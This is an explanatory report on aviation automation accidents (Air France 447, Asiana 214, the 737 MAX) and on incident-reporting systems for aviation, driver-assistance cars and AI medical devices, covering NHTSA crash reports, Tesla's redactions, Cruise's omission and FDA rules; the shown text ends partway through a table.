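On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. For almost two years, investigators had little more than floating wreckage and 24 maintenance messages the aircraft had sent automatically. The messages indicated faulty airspeed measurements but did not record what the pilots had done. In 2011, a search team recovered both flight recorders from a depth of about 3,900 metres, and France's investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

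The BEA found that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The captain was on a rest break. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

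The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. If the crew had kept the aircraft level with steady thrust, they would probably have had working instruments again soon. The stall warning then made recovery harder. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data on the wing's angle as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again.

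This accident fits Bainbridge's account, because the automation handled the easy part of the flight and control returned to the pilots at the hardest moment. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Overtrust does not explain the accident as well. Nothing suggests that the co-pilots expected the autopilot to work without airspeed data, and the BEA attributed much of their early response to surprise.

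The BEA also studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s and A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. All of them landed safely, but 13 flights are too few to show that the fault was minor. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 13 safe outcomes are compatible with a crash in as many as one in five such events.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear, and the pilots were landing by eye because the radio beam that normally guides the descent was out of service. The captain at the controls was still training on the 777, and an instructor sat beside him.

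According to the NTSB's 2014 report, the aircraft was too high, and at about 1,600 feet the captain selected an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into "hold", a mode in which it leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. The captain thought the autothrottle would still maintain the target speed of 137 knots. The crew noticed the low speed only at about 200 feet, and the aircraft was about 30 knots too slow when it hit the seawall.

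His belief would have been correct for most of the 777's modes, in which the autothrottle comes back on by itself if the speed drops too far, but it doesn't do so in hold mode. In Lee and See's terms, his trust lacked functional specificity, meaning that it didn't distinguish between the system's modes.

The NTSB faulted the crew for poor monitoring and for waiting too long to abandon the landing. It also listed the system's complexity as a contributing factor, and found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained the system adequately. Before the accident, test pilots from US and European regulators had criticised a similar gap in the autothrottle of the newer Boeing 787.

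This accident provides the best evidence of overtrust among those discussed here. Investigators knew what the autothrottle does in hold mode, and the captain survived to tell them what he had expected it to do. Hindsight may have affected his account, but the recorded lever movements and falling speed are consistent with it.

### The 737 MAX and a function pilots had not heard of

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, whose engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted higher and further forward. When the nose is already high, these engines make pulling it up further easier than certification rules allow.

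Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally. A pilot could counter this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS would start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

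Suppose each sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. Software that uses one sensor will act wrongly at the same rate. Software that acts only when two independent sensors agree will act wrongly only if both fail in the same hour, which would happen about once in 10 billion hours. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and switches itself off if they disagree too much.

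Boeing designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and made it more powerful. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the FAA group that decides what pilots must learn did not. That group had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pilots who already flew the older 737 could qualify for the MAX with a short computer course that didn't mention MCAS.

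A pilot can't match their trust to the reliability of a function they have never heard of. They don't know when it should act, so they can't notice that it is acting at the wrong time. They can see its effects, but have to explain them by something they know. Pilots had learned to recognise a runaway stabiliser, which typically moves continuously, and to cut off power to its motor. MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and stopped whenever the pilot used the trim switch. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagree. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to his first officer, who lost control.

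Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. Its simulator tests of that assumption left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would cause. The misplaced trust in this case was largely Boeing's trust in the pilots.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the Ethiopian crash. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to warn pilots in the manual about repeated nose-down movements and tell them to cut off power to the stabiliser if these occurred. The warning didn't name MCAS, though Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but at their high speed they couldn't move the stabiliser with the manual wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew had been warned, but the remedy was much harder to carry out than the instructions implied.

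Ethiopia's final report took almost four years. The NTSB, which had taken part because Boeing is American, agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. It also complained that Ethiopia had not properly attached the NTSB's comments to the report, and published them itself.

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the reliance on a single sensor, the missing information, the assumptions about pilots and a badly calibrated replacement sensor. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, attributed both accidents to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS. That fairly summarises the disclosure failure, which was the subject of the case, but it leaves out the system's design, which even a pilot who knew all about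 MCAS would have had to counteract.

### Learning from flights that land safely

The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before the crash encountered the same fault. They cut off power to the stabiliser, which allowed them to land safely. In the maintenance log, they mentioned the disagreeing instruments but not the stall warning or the switches they had used to cut the power. The next crew therefore took off without knowing about the warning or how the previous crew had dealt with the fault.

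A failure to share a warning between airlines led to the main US system for reporting aviation mistakes. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance to land near Washington and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

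In 1975 the FAA invited people to report such incidents and promised not to use the reports against them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, aviation workers were wary of confiding in the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the programme. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

Anyone can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but most come from people who work in aviation. The sender's name is on a detachable strip, which NASA stamps with the date and returns as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and removes identifying details from the report. It passes information about urgent hazards to the FAA or others who can fix them, and puts a selection of reports in a public database.

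The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections for people who report incidents. First, the FAA can't use a report as evidence for a penalty unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided they reported the incident within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. This second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not reveal a lack of competence, and was the person's first in five years. The table applies these rules to hypothetical cases.

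| What a pilot reports within ten days | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Flying through an assigned altitude by mistake | The FAA may record a violation but imposes no fine or suspension |
| Making the same mistake three years after another violation | The FAA may impose a penalty, but can't use the report as evidence |
| Ignoring the assigned altitude deliberately, without committing a crime | The FAA may impose a penalty, but can't use the report as evidence |
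| Landing so hard that the aircraft needs major structural repairs | NASA sends the report, with the pilot's name, to the NTSB and the FAA |
| Smuggling drugs | NASA sends the report, with the pilot's name, to the Justice Department and the FAA |

Because accidents are excluded, a pilot is protected for an error that nearly killed people but not for the same error if it did kill them. The exclusion makes more sense as a way of collecting information than as a judgement of the pilot's conduct. Investigators will examine an accident anyway, but they may never hear of a near miss unless someone reports it.

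NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. NASA credits the reporting system with contributing to changes such as the rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. But it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

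### Why voluntary reports can't provide a rate

Even two million reports are not enough to calculate how often pilots rely too much on automation, because the number of reports depends on people's willingness to file them as well as on the number of incidents. Suppose an autothrottle surprises pilots 1,000 times a year. If they report 5% of these events one year and 10% the next, after a well-publicised crash, NASA receives 50 reports and then 100, although the autothrottle is no worse. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of reports enter the database, so a researcher might find ten cases in the first year and 20 in the second.

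The FAA advises against using the reports to establish trends or estimate how common different events are. NASA doesn't verify them, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. The penalty waiver may also skew which events get reported. A pilot who missed an assigned altitude because of a confusing autopilot mode has more reason to file than one who caught the same confusion in time, because only the first has a penalty to avoid.

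Overtrust also limits voluntary reporting, because a pilot who doesn't notice that the automation failed can't report it. The reports will therefore contain many automation surprises that crews caught but few omission errors that they never discovered.

Airlines can fill part of this gap by analysing recorder data from ordinary flights. If software finds 40 unstable approaches in 10,000 landings, the airline has a rate of 0.4% that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Pilots' reports may then explain why those approaches were unstable. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes voluntary reports as complementary to mandatory, statistical and monitoring systems, and they work best in that role.

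### Protection from blame after people have died

Aviation calls its compromise between learning and punishment "just culture". A 2014 European Union regulation defines it as a culture that doesn't punish people for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. It is hard to decide where an honest mistake becomes gross negligence, and who should judge. Pilots would like the judges to be people who understand flying, while bereaved families may distrust a profession that judges its own members.

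In 2006 ICAO gave safety information more protection from use in court against pilots and other operational staff. The Flight Safety Foundation welcomed the change in *FSF Applauds ICAO Amendment to Annex 13* (2006). The protection does not stop prosecutions. French prosecutors pursued Air France and Airbus for manslaughter over Flight 447, and an appeal court was still hearing the case in late 2025, 13 years after the BEA's final report.

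An accident investigation doesn't stop speculation. India's preliminary report on the 2025 Air India crash, which killed 260 people according to The Tribune, paraphrased one exchange from the cockpit recording. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't. The investigators didn't identify the speakers, but within days news organisations were reporting which pilot was under suspicion.

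The criminal case against Boeing concerned disclosure rather than the crashes themselves. Prosecutors alleged that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS.

| Date | Step in the criminal case |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Prosecutors charge Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but defer prosecution; Boeing admits responsibility for the acts charged |
| December 2023 | An appeals court calls the families' challenge premature |
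| May 2024 | Prosecutors say Boeing has broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance and ethics programme |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
| December 2024 | A judge rejects the plea agreement |
| May 2025 | Boeing and the prosecutors sign a non-prosecution agreement |
| November 2025 | The judge dismisses the charge at the prosecutors' request |
| March 2026 | The appeals court rejects the families' petitions |

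The judge had rejected the guilty plea partly because of a diversity provision. Fortune (2025) reports that the delay helped Boeing, and that after six months of renegotiation both the plea and the charge were dropped. Under the new agreement, Boeing must pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the agreement.

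In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that the families' objections to the 2021 agreement were moot because Boeing's breach had already ended the agreement. It also held that it had no power to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer complained that the court had found their challenge too early in 2023 and too late in 2026. In April, the families asked the full court to review the decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

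Payments from a $444.5 million fund for the victims' estates were set to begin in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). The fund averages about $1.3 million for each person killed. Civil cases have continued separately, and in one an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). Southwest Airlines' pilots' union is also suing Boeing over what it calls false assurances about the MAX's safety. The US Supreme Court declined to stop that case in February 2026 (Brill, 2026, *Justices Reject Boeing Bid To Weigh Union's 737 Max Suit*).

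No jury has decided whether Boeing was guilty of the conspiracy. The only employee to stand trial, a former chief technical pilot, was acquitted in 2022. The case still weakens the claim that trying to assign blame always suppresses information. Prosecutors and Congress obtained internal messages that Boeing had not volunteered, and the 2021 agreement made Boeing's admissions public.

The reasons for protecting a pilot who reports a mistake don't apply to a company that conceals one. The pilot gives the regulator information it wouldn't otherwise have, and may stop reporting if doing so leads to suspension. The company withholds such information, so treating it leniently rewards the behaviour that confidential reporting is meant to prevent. A safety investigation can protect its witnesses while prosecutors pursue deliberate deception with evidence they gather themselves, which is broadly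 the intent of Annex 13.

### What cars and clinics could copy

Aviation has advantages that other industries can't easily reproduce. Airline crashes are rare enough that experts can spend years investigating each one, while US police record about six million road crashes a year. Within days, regulators can reach every airline that flies a particular aircraft, whereas private drivers may never open their car's manual.

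Pilots also have unusually strong reasons to report hazards. They are on board if the aircraft crashes, and airlines know that a rival's accident can frighten their own passengers. A doctor who follows bad advice from software isn't injured along with the patient. Confidential reporting in medicine also needs legal protection that only legislators can provide, because a health regulator can't waive a patient's right to sue the way the FAA can waive its own penalties. NASA notes that healthcare has built reporting systems on the ASRS model, but these systems don't give doctors the same incentive to report that pilots have.

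Other parts of the system would be easier to transfer to cars. Carmakers could record the automation's mode and the driver's actions for minutes instead of seconds, and independent investigators could have a right to the data. Carmakers are in some ways better placed than airlines were in 1976, because a connected car can log every time a driver takes over, without relying on voluntary reports. If people outside the company could see those logs, they could compare crashes with ordinary trips, which crash files alone don't allow.

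Investigators can't examine every road crash, but they could examine a random sample of crashes with automation on. With a random sample of 400, they could estimate the share involving a particular failure to within about five percentage points. They couldn't do this with hand-picked crashes, however many they examined. Clinics may not know there is a failure to investigate. An aircraft crash is obvious, but a tumour that software missed may go undetected for years, and by then nobody may connect it with the software.

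## Crash reports that companies must file, and what they leave out

Unlike pilots, who can choose whether to report a mistake, carmakers in the United States have had to report certain crashes involving driving automation to NHTSA since 2021, under its Standing General Order. But a company can report only the crashes it knows about, and it can ask NHTSA to withhold the most informative parts of a report from the public.

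### What companies must report

The order applies to 106 carmakers, equipment suppliers and operators of automated cars, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Drivers don't have to report anything. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, and the crash had at least one of five outcomes. The deadline runs from the day the company learns of the crash.

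| Outcome | Deadline before June 2025 | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies | 1 day | 5 days |
| Someone goes to hospital for treatment | 1 day | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day | 5 days |
| An airbag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | 5 days for Levels 3 to 5; no longer a trigger for Level 2 |

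NHTSA relaxed the one-day deadline because it put a heavy burden on companies, which had to keep staff available at weekends, and because the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. For vehicles with Level 3 to 5 automation, companies must also file monthly reports of many less serious crashes, such as those with more than $1,000 of property damage.

Under the 30-second rule, a company must report a crash even if the system switched off just before impact. The rule also makes the reports easy to misread, because "engaged" covers a system that was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, and even a failed attempt to switch it on. At 70 mph a car travels more than half a mile in that time, so the word doesn't establish that the automation was driving when the car crashed.

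A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA receives this information but withholds it from the public until its chief counsel rules on the request. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

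The order remains in force until April 2028. NHTSA asked for comments in March 2026 and received 14, including one from the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026). Most supported a three-year extension but proposed changes to the order. NHTSA left the order unchanged and in May asked the White House budget office to approve three more years of data collection.

### Why Tesla reports so many crashes and Ford so few

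In its report on the two fatal Ford crashes, the NTSB also examined how many Level 2 crashes each carmaker reported from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total. The next highest figure was 99, and Ford reported 35. Nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each.

These differences partly reflect how companies learn of crashes. Teslas send crash data to the company, which cited this data as its source for 83% of its reports. Ford's cars also send data to the company, but the data doesn't show whether an airbag has deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it. In Philadelphia the car had automatically called the emergency services, but the crash data it sent to Ford didn't show whether BlueCruise was on.

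Data transmission doesn't explain the whole gap. The 17% of Tesla's reports that didn't rely on it come to about 415, still four times as many as any other carmaker filed. Without transmitted data, Tesla would presumably have filed more than 415, because it would have heard about some of the other crashes from owners or the press. Tesla's customers probably drive many more miles with automation on, though its system could also crash more often.

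The order gives companies little reason to find out more. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, says a company must update a report if it receives new information but doesn't have to look for any. A carmaker whose cars transmit no data can therefore comply while reporting almost no crashes. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturer of any crash the order covers.

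### Missing miles and missing records

Even a complete list of crashes would not show which system is safest, because companies don't have to report how many cars they have sold or how far people drive with the automation on. The two companies in this table are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 2 billion | 100 million |
| Crashes reported | 200 | 20 |
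| Reported crashes per 10 million miles | 1 | 2 |
| Share of its crashes the company learns of | 100% | 25% |
| Actual crashes per 10 million miles | 1 | 8 |

Company A could report ten times as many crashes as Company B even if its system crashes one-eighth as often per mile. To compare their crash rates, a regulator needs to know how many miles each company's system drives and what share of crashes each company misses, and NHTSA collects neither. A fair comparison would also have to account for road type.

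US carmakers must report crashes in which their automation was engaged, but, as the Ford investigations showed, they have no duty to record whether it was. NHTSA had planned to consider adding automation to the rules for event data recorders, which nearly all new American cars have, but it dropped the plan in 2025. If the car has no record, the company may have to rely on the driver's account, and the driver may not remember or may want to blame the car.

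### Matching redacted reports to known deaths

In almost every Level 2 report, Tesla redacts the narrative, the software version and whether conditions were suitable for the system. In September 2026 the electric-car news site Electrek began publishing the results of an effort to identify the crashes. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) compares the details Tesla leaves visible, including the city, month, time of day, car model and speed, with police statements and local news. He then checks that no other crash that month fits.

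By 15 October Lambert had matched nine fatal crashes, none of which the police or the press had publicly linked to driver assistance. They included the two in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

A match in Moraine, Ohio, shows how the method works and where it could go wrong. A motorcyclist died there in July 2025 after a collision at about 8:15 p.m. Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla's own data confirms* (2026) links the death to a Tesla report of a fatal motorcycle crash in Moraine that month, at 8:09 p.m. local time. Local news outlets described the other vehicle as a sedan, but Tesla's report lists a Model X, which is an SUV.

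The match is still convincing, although Electrek could compare only the time of day because NHTSA publishes the month of a crash but not the day. If crashes were spread evenly around the clock, an unrelated one would happen within six minutes of the police time about once in 120 cases, and Moraine had no other fatal motorcycle crash that month. In a city with 30 other fatal crashes that month, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one happened that close to the police time. Matches in large cities therefore depend much more on the model of the car and other details.

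A crash in Vineland, New Jersey, is a better test. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a 68-year-old man in an oncoming SUV. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert found the crash in news coverage and noted that it was missing from the federal data. It appeared in the next release with the status "Verified Engaged", according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*. Because he chose the crash before seeing Tesla's report, he couldn't have selected it to match what the report said.

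Even a correct match doesn't show that automation caused the crash. In Clute, Texas, a Tesla left the road at 104 mph with driver assistance engaged, according to Tesla's report, and police suspected a medical emergency. The driver might also have been pressing the accelerator, as in the Katy crash. The visible fields don't show whether a car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. In some cases, Lambert infers that it was Full Self-Driving because the car was turning at a junction or had reached a stop sign.

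The matches show that a company can tell the federal regulator that automation was in use while local investigators may not know. Lambert thinks the police in Vineland probably didn't know that driver assistance was engaged. In Batavia, Illinois, a passenger died when a Tesla turning left hit a pickup truck, and local prosecutors are reviewing the case. Prosecutors need to know what the car was doing to decide whether to charge a driver.

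### Reconciling two counts of Tesla's crashes

Lambert writes that Tesla has reported "nearly 4,000 crashes", and Electrek gives the exact number of reports as 3,953. The NTSB counted 2,439 incidents in data from the same regulator. Both put Tesla's share at about 85%.

Different end dates probably explain most of the gap. The NTSB's count ends in December 2025, while Electrek's seems to run into the summer of 2026. The extra 1,514 reports would average about 190 a month over eight months. That is plausible, since *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes for July 2026, the highest monthly figure so far.

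Some of the extra reports may be repeats. A company can file several reports on one crash, and before June 2025 it had to update its report on every crash with a death, a hospital visit or an injured vulnerable road user. Late reports may also have added crashes from before 2026. By September 2025 NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports filed several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The figure of 3,953 is therefore best read as a count of reports, and the number of separate crashes is probably somewhat lower.

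The NTSB's figure works out to about 45 crashes a month, so July's 236 is roughly five times that. Without the number of miles driven, nobody outside Tesla can tell how much of the increase comes from wider use. Lambert himself says Tesla's high total isn't necessarily a problem, because its customers probably drive more miles with automation than anyone else's.

### Tesla's case for confidentiality

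Tesla argues that it would "suffer financial harm" if its crash data became public, because competitors could use the information to judge its progress. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter about eight reported incidents, relies on an exemption in US freedom of information law for confidential business information. Under a 2019 Supreme Court decision that NHTSA cites in the order, information qualifies if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company doesn't have to prove that disclosure would do it substantial competitive harm.

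The commercial argument has some merit, because a detailed narrative might reveal what the software detected and how it responded, which could help a rival. But according to Lambert, General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Some of the harm Tesla fears might also come from customers learning about real faults, and preventing that is a poor reason for secrecy.

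Electrek found only two Tesla reports without a redacted narrative. One was blank, and in the other Tesla explained that it had filed the report by mistake and that driver assistance had not been involved. Electrek concludes that Tesla publishes a narrative only when it makes the company look good. A single report is weak evidence for that, but Electrek also points to the Katy crash, after which Tesla readily disclosed that the driver had pressed the accelerator.

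In May 2026 Tesla removed the redactions from the narratives in all 17 crash reports on its robotaxis, automated taxis that then carried a safety monitor. In seven crashes, another road user hit a Tesla that had stopped or was barely moving, according to the narratives in Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. In eight, the Tesla hit a stationary object, such as a fence, a chain or a parked truck. Remote operators were driving in two of those eight, after the safety monitor had asked for help. Electrek, usually a harsh critic of Tesla, concluded that the automation was not at fault in most of the 17 crashes, so secrecy had probably made the robotaxis look worse than they were.

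### What Cruise did not tell regulators

Tesla's redactions keep information from the public but not from NHTSA. But Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, left a crucial fact out of its reports to the agency.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

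Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's staff planned to play a video of the whole event instead of describing it, and they never mentioned the dragging aloud. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

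Under the Standing General Order, Cruise had to file one written report within a day and an update within ten days. Both described the collision but omitted the dragging, for which Cruise was responsible. A bad connection can't explain an omission from written reports. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting media reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact.

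| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| October 2023 | California Public Utilities Commission | Suspended its permits to carry passengers in driverless cars |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of closer supervision |
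| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred for three years |

In the agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The financial penalties totaled about $2.1 million, very little compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. Losing the permits did much more damage. Cruise stopped all driverless service, recalled 950 cars and lost its chief executive, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

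Regulators could prove the omission because the car had recorded video. If a Level 2 car records neither video nor the state of its automation, a company could leave out something just as important with little risk that anyone would notice.

### Waymo's published miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes much of what is missing from the federal data on Level 2 systems. Its reports to NHTSA include detailed narratives. Its website lists crashes, which outsiders can compare with NHTSA's database, and gives the miles its cars have driven without a human driver in each city, so anyone can calculate a crash rate.

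In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The result depends on estimates of how many minor injuries human drivers never report, but the data are public, so critics can repeat the calculation with different assumptions.

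Waymo has an easier task than Ford because it runs its own fleet and learns of every crash. Its example is more relevant to Tesla, whose cars already transmit the data needed to count both crashes and miles. But a crash rate for a Level 2 system would measure the combined performance of the car and its driver. Judging the system alone would also require knowing how often drivers stepped in to prevent a crash.

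### Recorders in European cars

The European Union relies more on requirements for the car itself. Since July 2024, it has required every new passenger car to have a recorder that stores the state of the car's safety and accident-avoidance systems around a collision. The NTSB notes that the rules cover the features that make up partial automation, such as adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering, although the rules don't mention partial automation by name. A separate United Nations regulation requires cars with Level 3 lane-keeping systems to log each time the system switches on or off or prompts the driver to take over.

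With records like these, investigators would not have needed Ford's voluntary recording to learn whether BlueCruise was on. But these records don't give the public an equivalent of NHTSA's database. EU law requires the recorder data to be anonymous and lets national authorities obtain it only for accident research and for work such as approving vehicle systems. Popa reports that the Dutch file on Tesla's driver assistance is also sealed.

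## Reports of failures in AI medical devices

A company that makes medical devices has to report an injury only if it learns that its device may have contributed, whereas a carmaker has to report a serious crash if its automation was on, whether or not the automation caused it. The medical rule works reasonably well for a pacemaker whose battery dies, but badly for software that misreads a scan. A doctor also read the scan, so the company may not learn that its software contributed to the injury.

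### Who must report a device problem

The FDA receives more than two million reports a year about medical devices of all kinds, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. The agency has published them in its MAUDE database. The duties in the table come from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

| Who | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that could kill or seriously injure if it recurred |
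|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Tells the FDA within 30 days | Tells the FDA within 30 days | Tells the FDA within 30 days |
| Importer | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days | Tells the manufacturer within 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient centre | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | Tells the manufacturer within 10 working days | No duty |
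| Doctor's office or patient | No duty | No duty | No duty |

Each deadline runs from the day the organisation becomes aware of the event. Hospital staff are often the first to see a device fail, but their hospital has no duty to report a failure that hurt nobody. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* reports that even when a patient is harmed, staff may not connect the harm with a device or know how to report it, and many work in places where reporting is rare.

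In March 2026 the FDA announced that a new system would replace MAUDE by the end of May and publish reports in real time. Reporting duties stay the same, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

### Why a wrong reading may not be a malfunction

The Code of Federal Regulations' *How does FDA define the terms used in this part?* defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim on the device's label. If a program is labelled as finding 90% of cancers, it can miss ten in every 100 and still perform as labelled. A radiologist who overlooks one of those ten because the program did not flag it has made an omission error, but the program has not malfunctioned.

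Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give a similar example. If software estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can call that a malfunction, because the estimate also implied a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. The fault shows only across a group of patients, such as when the software estimates an 80% chance for each of 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease.

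Small hospitals may never see enough cases to notice such a fault. Suppose a new scanner reduces the cancer program's detection rate from 90% to 80%. A hospital with 100 cancer patients can expect 20 misses instead of ten, and a program that still worked as labelled would miss at least 20 only about once in 500 times. A hospital with 20 cancer patients can expect four misses instead of two, but a program that still worked as labelled would miss at least four 13% of the time. To count the misses, both hospitals would also have to know about every cancer, including those that the software and the radiologist both missed.

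A wrong reading can be reportable even if the device did not malfunction. Manufacturers must report any death or serious injury to which their device may have contributed, and Babic and colleagues note that user error counts as a possible contribution. But someone has to connect a late diagnosis with a scan from two years earlier, know that software analysed the scan, and suspect that the software influenced the doctor. In trials, clinicians often follow wrong advice, and researchers can detect this because they know what the advice was. In a hospital, the patient's file may contain only the doctor's conclusion, without the software's advice.

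### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues searched for reports filed from 2010 to 2023 about 823 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the same period. They found 943 reports, of which 91% described malfunctions. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 and a home blood-glucose monitor for 275, which together make up 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues also say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product categories in their table add up to 82%.

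As with carmakers' crash reports, a large number of reports doesn't show that a product is dangerous. Many of the glucose-monitor reports described mistakes by users, such as using expired test strips. A remote heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right person.

The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need.

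| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
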